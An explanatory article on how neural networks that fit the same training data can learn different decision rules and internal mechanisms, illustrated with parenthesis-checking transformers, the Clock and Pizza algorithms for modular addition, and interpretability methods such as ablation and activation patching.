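# Decision mechanisms in neural networks: how robust they are and how they can be redirected

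## What is a decision mechanism, and why does low training loss not determine it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers that control these steps. The numbers start out more or less random, and training adjusts them until the network produces the right outputs on a collection of examples. The people who train a network therefore know which outputs they trained it to produce, but not necessarily how it computes them, and there is usually more than one way to do so. Two networks can produce the same output on every training example through different computations, then disagree on an input unlike any of those examples.

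### Weights, layers and training

Researchers call the adjustable numbers weights. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency, describes them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. A network consists of many small connected units, and each connection has one weight. *AI-ANNE* (2025), a paper on running small networks on microcontrollers, gives the arithmetic for a unit with one input. The unit multiplies the incoming number x by the weight w and adds a constant b, the bias, to get w·x + b. A unit with several inputs sums the products before adding the bias. The unit then applies a simple fixed function to the result, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

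Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image-processing network might detect edges or basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that reads a sequence of symbols. Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from other positions. It computes the weights from the input, so one word may draw heavily on another several places back. A layer usually holds several heads, followed by a block of ordinary units. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), heads and blocks pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream,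 which each one reads from and adds its output to.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the training loss. For a network that assigns probabilities to the possible answers, the usual loss is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. For each example, −log p is close to zero when the network is confident in the correct answer and large when it is confident in a wrong one. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower it, moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeating this many times. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) call a setting of the weights a minimizer when its loss is below some small threshold. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on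 a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

### Outputs, rule and mechanism

People often say that a network "has learned the task" without distinguishing between its outputs on the training data, its decision rule, and its mechanism. The outputs on the training data are a finite list of answers. The decision rule maps inputs to outputs, including inputs outside the training data. The mechanism is the internal computation the network uses to carry out the rule, including which input features it relies on.

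Cognitive scientists drew part of this distinction about forty years ago. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, recall that Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent when they also do so by the same algorithm on the same basic operations. David Marr's levels of analysis likewise separate which function a system computes from how it computes it. The rule belongs to Marr's computational level and the mechanism to his algorithmic level. But training data don't establish even weak equivalence, because they fix the function only at the points in the sample. So matching the training outputs doesn't determine the rule, and even knowing the rule wouldn't determine the mechanism.

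Networks can do well on the training data by using different mechanisms, as an example from Lubana and colleagues shows. In most image datasets, the background correlates with the kind of object in the picture. One network can then reach the right label by identifying the object's shape, and another by identifying the background. The background is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in training but has no lasting connection with it. Both networks do well on in-distribution inputs, which are drawn in the same way as the training data. They can give different answers on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind the training data did not contain, such as a familiar object against the wrong background.

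### Two rules for parentheses

Photographs make the point vivid but leave the rules vague. Strings of parentheses allow an exact version. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, consider networks that read a string of opening and closing parentheses and answer True or False. Write o(j) for the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) for the number of closing ones, and let n be the length of the string. Two rules are then:

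- Equal-Count answers True exactly when o(n) = c(n). Order plays no part.
- Nested answers True exactly when o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n. No prefix may contain more closing parentheses than opening ones.

The balance o(j) − c(j), worked out symbol by symbol, decides both.

| String | Balance after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True |
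| "((()" | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False |
| "())(" | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False |

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) draw strings of parentheses as paths that step up for an opening parenthesis and down for a closing one. A string satisfies Equal-Count if its path ends at the height where it began. It satisfies Nested if the path also never drops below that height. The string "())(" satisfies Equal-Count but not Nested, because its path drops below the starting height at the third step.

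Every nested string has equal counts, so the rules disagree only when Equal-Count answers True and Nested answers False. Of the sixteen strings of length four, ten have unequal counts and fail both rules. Two, "(())" and "()()", pass both. The other four, "())(", ")(()", ")()(" and "))((", pass only Equal-Count. Among strings with m parentheses of each kind, exactly one in m + 1 is nested, so the rules disagree on a larger share of equal-count strings as length grows. At forty symbols, they disagree on twenty out of every twenty-one.

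Now suppose we remove all the separating strings from the training data, so that every remaining example passes both rules or fails both. A network that follows Equal-Count and one that follows Nested then give the same answer on every training example. The weights affect the loss only through the outputs on these examples, so the two networks have the same loss if they are equally confident. Once a network answers every example correctly and confidently, gradient descent has almost nothing left to correct, whichever rule the network follows. Adding more examples of the same kind would not change this.

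Developers normally test a trained network on data they set aside at random. This test can detect a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot distinguish Equal-Count from Nested, because the test strings, like the training strings, satisfy both rules or neither.

Other rules also fit every remaining example. One is "True if the counts are equal and the string begins with an opening parenthesis", which fits because all nested strings begin that way. It gives the same answer as Equal-Count on "())(" and the same answer as Nested on ")(()". We can invent any number of such rules, as long as they differ only on strings that the data leave out.

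*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when many distinct solutions, such as different weight settings, perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a narrower measure that counts only the ways of fitting the data that lead to different out-of-distribution predictions. The narrower measure is more useful here because many differences in weights don't affect any decision.

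When the training loss does not determine which rule a network learns, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the properties of a learning procedure that determine which of the available solutions it returns. The number of layers, the random starting weights and the order of the examples can all matter. Experiments are needed to tell how strong these influences are, but networks that Li and colleagues trained on data that fit more than one rule did not all learn the same one.

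### One rule, two mechanisms

Two networks that both follow Nested may still carry it out differently. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, contains two designs for recognising nested strings.

One mechanism keeps a running count. The network represents each opening parenthesis as +1 and each closing one as −1. A head in the first layer averages these values over all symbols up to position j, which gives the balance divided by j. A unit then computes an error signal, which is the size of this average if it is negative and zero otherwise. A head in the second layer averages the error signals and delivers the result to the last position. The string counts as nested if the final balance and the average error are both zero. For "())(" the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the error signals are 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. Their average is 1/12, so the string fails.

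The other design cancels matching pairs. Each position starts with a marker for "not yet matched". In the first round, the network finds every opening parenthesis with a closing one immediately to its right and clears both markers. In the second, it skips the cleared positions and again looks for matching neighbours. It accepts the string if no markers remain. For "(())", the network clears the inner pair in the first round and the outer pair in the second. For "())(", the first round leaves ")(", which never matches. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) draws the same contrast between this repeated matching and the running balance.

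With two rounds, the cancelling design handles only strings in which at most two parentheses are open at once, so the network wrongly rejects "((()))". *The Transformer Cookbook* extends the design to any fixed depth by adding rounds, but each version still fails beyond some depth. The two designs therefore follow the same rule on shallow strings but differ on deep ones. Whether two networks "have the same rule" depends on which inputs are considered, so anyone who claims they do should specify the inputs.

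*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a task that a network can solve in two ways. Given a list of n whole numbers between 1 and n, the network must decide whether each number from 1 to n appears exactly once, so 3, 1, 2 passes and 1, 2, 2 fails. It can sort the list and compare the result with the numbers 1 to n in order. Or it can look for duplicates, because a list of n numbers without duplicates must contain all n possible values. Both methods give the same answer on every such list.

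Sun and Toneva argue that whether two computations, such as sorting upwards and sorting downwards, count as the same mechanism must depend on a chosen level of description, because a definition without one leads to absurd results. Lubana and colleagues instead call two networks mechanistically similar when the same changes to the input leave the performance of both intact, for instance when swapping the background harms neither. This definition works very well for distinguishing reliance on shape from reliance on background, but it can only detect differences that show in the outputs. By this standard, sorting and searching for duplicates would be one mechanism, and telling them apart requires looking inside the networks.

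Examining a network's internals carries the opposite risk of finding too many differences. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the computation unchanged. Researchers often describe a mechanism with a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they propose carries out a behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that two circuits can differ in structure and still implement the same computation.

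### Intervening on a mechanism

Three operations on activations recur in this research, and the running-count network serves to illustrate them all.

Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. The simplest form, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), sets an activation to zero. Other forms substitute the component's average value or its value on some other input, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice can alter the result. Suppose a researcher ablates the error signal in the running-count network. Only the check on the final balance remains, so the network now follows Equal-Count. But its answers don't change on training data without separating strings, and a researcher who tested the ablation only on that data would conclude that the error signal does nothing. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks,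 where an ablation that barely affected familiar inputs had large effects on new ones.

Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. For "(())" the averaged balance at the last position is 0, and for "((()" it is 1/2. If the 0 replaces the 1/2 while the network processes "((()", the network answers True. This suggests that the activation carries the information the decision depended on. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) cautions that patching a single site leaves some hypotheses about the computation untested.

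A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change the network's behaviour in a chosen way. Adding a positive amount to the error signal at every position makes the network reject every string, even "(())", without changing any weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that ablation suggests a feature is necessary on a distribution of inputs, while steering suggests it is sufficient in a context. Whether a feature is necessary depends on the inputs, since the network in the example doesn't need the error signal for the training strings but does need it for "())(".

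### Three senses of robustness

The word "robust" covers three properties here, and evidence for one of them is poor evidence for another.

A rule is robust to new inputs if the network keeps following it when inputs no longer resemble the training data, whether or not it is the rule the network's makers intended. The two-round cancelling network's rule is not robust, as "((()))" shows. An Equal-Count network that accepts "())(" is applying its rule consistently, so its rule is robust in this sense, though its makers may have wanted a different one.

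A mechanism can be robust to damage, meaning that the network's decisions stay the same when some of the mechanism's parts are ablated. For example, a network with two copies of the counting machinery, each sufficient on its own, could lose one without changing its answers. This redundancy protects the rule equally well whether the rule is good or bad.

Finally, a solution can be robust to further training, meaning that the old mechanism still operates after fine-tuning, possibly on different data, or after a researcher moves the weights and resumes gradient descent. Training an Equal-Count network on more of the same ambiguous strings would not push it to change. A few strings like "())(", labelled False, would immediately raise its loss. Gradient descent might then build the missing check on prefixes, or it might keep the old computation and add an exception for the new strings. Correct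 answers on those strings would not show which had happened.

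## Do networks trained on the same data learn the same rule?

Networks trained on the same data often learn different rules. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on parenthesis strings, leaving out every string on which the Equal-Count and Nested rules disagree. All 270 correctly classified at least 99% of new strings like those in training. On strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, 66 networks accepted every string, three rejected every string, and the rest accepted some and rejected others.

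### Three clusters of networks

The training set held 200,000 distinct strings of 2 to 40 symbols, and each network trained on the whole set five times. Half the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The test set held 1,000 strings that satisfied Equal-Count but not Nested, so a rejection rate of 0% indicates that a network follows Equal-Count, and a rate of 100% indicates that it follows Nested.

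The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each training step, so that weights that don't help lower the loss end up near zero. For each combination of settings they trained fifteen networks, using every pairing of five sets of random starting weights and three orderings of the same examples.

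Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers on the test strings and found clusters. One cluster had rejection rates near 0%, and another had high rates. A third consisted of 18 networks that gave almost identical answers and rejected about 55% of the strings. These 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise, a rule that Li and colleagues call First-Symbol.

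| Layers (90 networks each) | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90% | Followed First-Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

Li and colleagues' counts only partly support their reading of the clusters, which is that networks follow one rule or another, with little in between. The three columns of the table account for 112 of the 270 networks, and by the end of training only 53% had settled at a rejection rate below 20% or above 80%. The three-layer networks in particular were spread widely. "Learned Nested" therefore usually means that a network came close to Nested.

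Depth had a large effect on which rule the networks learned. No one-layer network learned Nested, which is consistent with the hand-built counting design described earlier needing two layers. Two-layer networks tended toward Nested, and only 2% of them had rejection rates below 20%. A third layer made Equal-Count more likely again. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference.

The effect of weight decay depended on the network's depth. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned Equal-Count, whereas 18 of the 30 trained without it followed First-Symbol. Weight decay also pushed three-layer networks toward Equal-Count, but it pushed two-layer networks toward Nested. At the strongest setting, every two-layer network learned Nested. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler depends on the network.

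Li and colleagues also compared networks that shared all their settings and differed only in their random starting weights, or only in the random order of the examples. The two had effects of similar size, and either could shift the rejection rate by ten percentage points or more, with a shift of over ninety in the most extreme case. The kind of network also made a difference. LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, all rejected more than 60% of the test strings.

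### First-Symbol as a leftover

First-Symbol is an odd rule for a network to end up with because it doesn't fit the training data. It labels all the True strings correctly but only half of the False ones, which would give an accuracy of about 75%, so the 18 networks must do something else on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that First-Symbol comes from a vestigial circuit, one that was useful only early in training. On this account, the network first learns a crude check on the opening symbol, then learns to count and to suppress the check wherever it would cause an error in training. Training doesn't penalise the old circuit's influence on other strings, so the circuit can still determine the network's output for them.

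Two observations support this explanation. First, First-Symbol survived only in networks trained without weight decay, which would have gradually removed the unused circuit. Second, one-layer networks that ended training with Equal-Count often went through periods of rejecting about 55% of the test strings. Using weights saved at five points in training, Li and colleagues confirmed that one-layer networks with this rejection rate almost always judged strings by their first symbol. But they didn't isolate the circuit, so the suppression remains a hypothesis.

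Networks that settled on the Nested rule, by contrast, often did so long after they had mastered the training strings. If training had stopped once accuracy was high, many of them would not yet have formed their final rule.

### Attention heads that predict the rule

Li and colleagues examined whether these networks could be told apart without the separating strings. Using only familiar strings, they looked for signs of Nested in how much attention each head gives to each symbol when the network reaches the end-of-string marker, where it produces its answer.

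A position in a string is a violation if the string up to and including that position has more closing parentheses than opening ones. Familiar strings can contain violations too. For example, "()))" has violations at its third and fourth positions, and it fails both rules. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention weights on the violations are all larger, or all smaller, than its weights on the other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

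Nearly all the hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently give more attention to the violations. Sign-matching heads give more attention to the violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. Sign-matching heads were far more common. Neither type appeared in the first layer of any network.

A hierarchical head was good evidence for Nested. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Lacking one was weaker evidence against Nested, because only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head.

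Depth and weight decay also predict the rule, so Li and colleagues tested whether the heads provide information that these settings don't. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a Nested network above a non-Nested one, where guessing scores 0.5. On held-out networks, the settings alone scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. But the heads predicted better when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the predictor's training data, scoring 0.73 against 0.54 for the settings.

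### When ablation reverses the expected result

If hierarchical heads carry out Nested, removing their attention patterns should weaken it. Li and colleagues removed the patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the test strings, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. The attention of sign-matching heads therefore worked against the rule, even though these heads had predicted Nested just as well. The two groups differed in the same way when the researchers ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern instead of an even spread.

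This reversal appears only when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the test strings. When they were sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings, both types tended to support Nested. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings, so the two sortings group the heads differently. A researcher with only familiar data would have predicted the rule correctly in most cases but would not have discovered which heads opposed it.

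Testing on familiar data also obscured the importance of attention. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and test strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues propose that backup circuits in the networks make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on other strings. If so, a network's robustness to damage can depend on the kind of input.

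Li and colleagues conjecture that the heads opposing a network's own rule are side effects of learning Nested, or that they work properly on familiar strings and malfunction on others. No one has directly tested either idea. The heads don't look like leftovers, because weight decay should have removed useless heads but instead made sign-matching heads more common.

A second experiment repeated part of this result with networks that turned English statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in training, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

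Li and colleagues analysed 79 six-layer transformers that differed almost only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. All 79 were perfect on familiar sentences, and on new ones they again fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Many had an early head that attended strongly to the main-clause auxiliary, and 76% of these networks followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. This time, ablating the heads had average effects below one percentage point. The heads were therefore predictive on a second task too, but the reversal did not recur. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

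### The Clock and the Pizza

The parenthesis networks followed different rules. Modular addition is the best-known possible example of trained networks following the same rule through two different mechanisms. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two algorithms for this task. Both begin by placing each number t on a circle, at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p. Training determines the whole number k, called the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face.

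The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. It uses the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

and then gives each candidate answer c the score

Clock score = cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The identities require the network to multiply one input by another. Attention can do this, because its weights themselves depend on the input.

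The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle at

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ).

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The direction of the midpoint is half the angle of the sum, except that it may point the opposite way. Doubling the angle removes that ambiguity, since opposite directions differ by 180° and doubling turns this into a full circle. Ordinary units can do the doubling without multiplying inputs, because cos 2t is roughly |cos t| − |sin t|, and two units that replace negative numbers with zero, one receiving x and the other −x, add up to |x|. The result is

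Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The only difference from the Clock score is the factor in front, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

In 10 + 3 with p = 12 and k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza finds the midpoint of the two points, (0.25, 0.07), which is in the direction 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. Both give 1, but with different leads. In the table, the lead is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer.

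| Inputs | Correct answer | Distance of midpoint from centre | Clock lead | Pizza lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the Pizza. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but a different sum. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three circles gave 91.4%, and six gave 100%.

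Zhong and colleagues found evidence for two algorithms by comparing two one-layer transformers trained with p = 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to give every position the same weight, so the attention could not multiply inputs. They measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. The Pizza formula implies a low value because its score for the correct answer depends on that difference. The value was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%.

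Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. By these measures, networks with mostly fixed attention were Pizzas and networks with mostly ordinary attention were Clocks, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention before they switched. Their explanation is that widening a network strengthens its ordinary units more than its attention.

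Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, so the Clock and the Pizza were not the only solutions. Zhong and colleagues left most of these other arrangements unexplained.

### One algorithm or two?

Later work has weakened the 2023 contrast between Clock and Pizza. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed attention, which should be Pizzas. Yet over the whole network, the Clock formula fitted the scores better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit).

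They traced this to a second, weaker frequency in most units, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term to the scores proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the term raises the correct answer's score where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles that make the same correction, but thought they contributed little to the final answers. Yip and colleagues found that the Pizza formula again fitted best, at 0.99 against 0.85, when they looked only at the part of the computation that takes absolute values. A network can therefore rely mainly on the Pizza algorithm and still produce scores that look like a Clock's, so scores alone don't reliably show which algorithm it uses.

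McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both sets.

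The networks do something similar but less exact. Units with a given frequency respond to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, including the correct answer and some wrong ones. Each frequency picks out a different group, so when the network adds the contributions, only the correct answer gets strong support from all of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that, if the units follow sine waves, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to give the correct answer a clear lead. In trained networks of all three kinds, the number of frequencies grew at about that rate. The researchers could also replace the units in many of the networks with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first layer.

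This argument doesn't by itself contradict Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues use "abstract algorithm" to mean a template that can be implemented in different ways, just as two programs can search a network of roads in the same order but store the roads differently. They allow that Clock and Pizza circuits may implement the template very differently. Whether two mechanisms are the same depends on the level of description, as Sun and Toneva argued in general.

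*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) also disputes the difference at the lower level. The researchers grouped the first-layer units by frequency and studied the activations of each group together. These activations should form a circle if the network has added the angles, and a filled disc if it has averaged the points. The researchers found discs in both kinds of network, including the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each.

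They repeated the comparison over hundreds of trained networks, recording which input pair excited each unit most. The distributions for networks with ordinary and fixed attention were only about 0.02 apart, where zero means identical. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The geometry did change when a network without attention received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its activations then formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

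So the 2023 claim that ordinary and fixed attention produce distinct algorithms now looks uncertain. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores still need explaining, but they may be differences of degree within one mechanism. Even if the original interpretation is right, Clock and Pizza would be two mechanisms for the same rule, because the networks correctly answer all 3,481 input pairs that are possible with p = 59.

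### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Networks that share an algorithm can still differ in ways that matter for robustness. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks on addition with p = 31 and varied the learning rule, the procedure that uses errors to change the weights. Every learning rule that led to a general solution produced the same wave-based algorithm. But with a standard rule, the algorithm occupied the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer, and many of the rest were almost unused. When they rescaled the learning signal to be the same size for every unit, the count rose to 254, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

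The spread-out networks lost less accuracy than the concentrated ones when Sager and colleagues deleted units at random. But the concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been idle. One training choice thus made the mechanism harder to damage but slower to adapt to a new task, without changing the algorithm.

A standard network came to rely on fewer units late in training. When it first fitted its training pairs, almost all of its units contributed about equally. The number in use fell as the network went from memorising those pairs to adding pairs it had not been trained on. Two networks with the same training loss may therefore be at quite different stages of this shift.

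### Memorising or generalising from context

Language models can learn a pattern from their input without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that small transformers acquire this ability in several forms, and that the form a network acquires can depend on which one develops first.

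The training sequences came from a fixed collection of K Markov chains. A Markov chain produces symbols one at a time, and the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities over ten symbols, and the network had to predict the next symbol. It could memorise the K tables, identify the chain from the sequence, and use that chain's table. Or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for chains outside the training collection. Either strategy can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, and Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of the four combinations.

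The circuit that generalises from pairs is an induction head, a well-known circuit of two attention layers. The first layer marks each position with the symbol that came before it. The second finds the positions marked with the current symbol and averages the symbols there, which are the ones that followed its earlier occurrences. The memorising circuit for pairs instead averages information about all the neighbouring pairs into one list of numbers that identifies the chain, and later units combine this list with the current symbol. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the memorising circuit's role by patching. When they copied the list from a sequence produced by one chain into the processing of a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain's table.

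With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went on to memorise, while with more they formed an induction head and generalised. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, memorising still took over after enough further training. Beyond that, the networks appear unable to store the tables reliably and should keep generalising.

Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 training steps. Very few were in between. They attribute this split to competition between circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, so it receives more of the correction from each error, and the other circuit learns more slowly. To test this, they slowed the induction head's learning without changing the network's design, and the threshold roughly doubled.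 When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

This case differs somewhat from that of the parenthesis networks, where Equal-Count and Nested fit the training data equally well. Here, memorising eventually gives a lower training loss than generalising when there are few enough chains to store. On Gibson and colleagues' account, then, the networks that diverged at 94 chains should all end up memorising if training continues. The seed determined how and when each network would reach that point, which matters a good deal to anyone who stops training earlier.

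### What moves networks from one solution to another

The widest survey of such factors covers recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update an internal state at each step. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 of these networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two values across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from a record of movements. They trained each network to a similar low loss, then measured how much networks from different random starts differed in their outputs on sequences twice as long as those in training, their internal activity over time, and their weights.

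| Increase in | Outputs on longer sequences | Internal activity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | more alike | less alike |
| Feature learning | less alike | more alike | less alike |
| Network width | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Pressure toward sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is how much a network changes its internal representations during training, rather than relying on its initial random ones. Sparse weights are mostly zero, and low-rank weights limit the network's activity to a few dominant patterns.

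Harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed, which would explain why the networks' activity and outputs converged. Their weights moved further apart at the same time, so comparing weights can be a misleading way to judge mechanisms. The feature-learning row is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to infer a rule from a network's internals, because stronger feature learning made the networks' activity more alike but their outputs on longer sequences less alike. Huang and Rajan suspect that these networks had overfitted the training task. Li and colleagues could predict a rule from one specific attention pattern, but in the recurrent networks, broadly similar activity on familiar inputs didn't guarantee similar outputs on other inputs.

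The two studies' different results on width don't necessarily conflict, because the studies changed different things. Li and colleagues, who found that the number of attention heads made no difference for parentheses, divided a fixed number of weights among more heads. Huang and Rajan made the whole network larger and held the strength of feature learning constant. The studies agree more closely on regularisation, the general name for pressures such as weight decay that keep the weights small or simple. In both, regularisation made networks with the same settings more alike, although for parentheses the rule they converged on changed with depth.

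The random seed had its largest effects where other factors left two solutions closely matched. One-layer parenthesis networks with weight decay learned Equal-Count with every seed, while three-layer networks with identical settings varied widely. The seed split the in-context learners at 94 chains but mattered far less well away from that number. The question-forming networks divided into two groups even though they shared every setting. Chance can also divide text classifiers. In earlier work, fine-tuned classifiers fell into clusters with different rules, and loss rose along the straight path between clusters. When two solutions are this closely matched, small changes to the training data may be enough to determine which one a network learns. Wang and Murfet used the data this way to choose between the two parenthesis rules.

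## How can one tell which mechanism a network uses?

Researchers find out which mechanism a network uses by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes, or by changing activations inside the network and letting the rest of the computation run. Observation alone is not enough, because activity can accompany a rule without producing it. For example, some attention heads in Li and colleagues' parenthesis networks predicted the Nested rule well even though they worked against it.

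### Changing one feature of the input

The simplest test is to find a feature that two candidate rules treat differently, build pairs of inputs that differ in that feature and as little else as possible, and compare the network's outputs on each pair. For the parenthesis rules, "(())" and "())(" make a good pair because they have the same number of each symbol and the same opening symbol, but only the first is correctly nested.

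If changing a feature changes the output, the output depends on that feature or on something else that changed with it. The pair "(())" and ")(()" also separates Nested from Equal-Count, but these strings begin with different symbols. A network that checks only the counts and the first symbol would treat this pair as a Nested network does, so someone who tried only this pair could confuse the two. Such side effects are harder to avoid in photographs. Pasting a cow onto a beach changes the lighting and the outline around the cow as well as the background.

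If changing a feature doesn't change the output, the feature made no difference on those inputs, though it may matter on others. For example, a network might answer "cow" when it detects either a cow's shape or a pasture. Replacing the pasture has no effect as long as the shape is visible, so the researcher also has to change the background in pictures where the shape is unclear.

Even a clear result does not settle how a network computes its answer internally. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task in which a single token (the unit of text a language model reads) at the start of the prompt served as a cue for which of two rules applied. With one cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy whatever followed it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training. Seven of ten small transformers learned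 both rules, so changing the cue was enough to change their answers.

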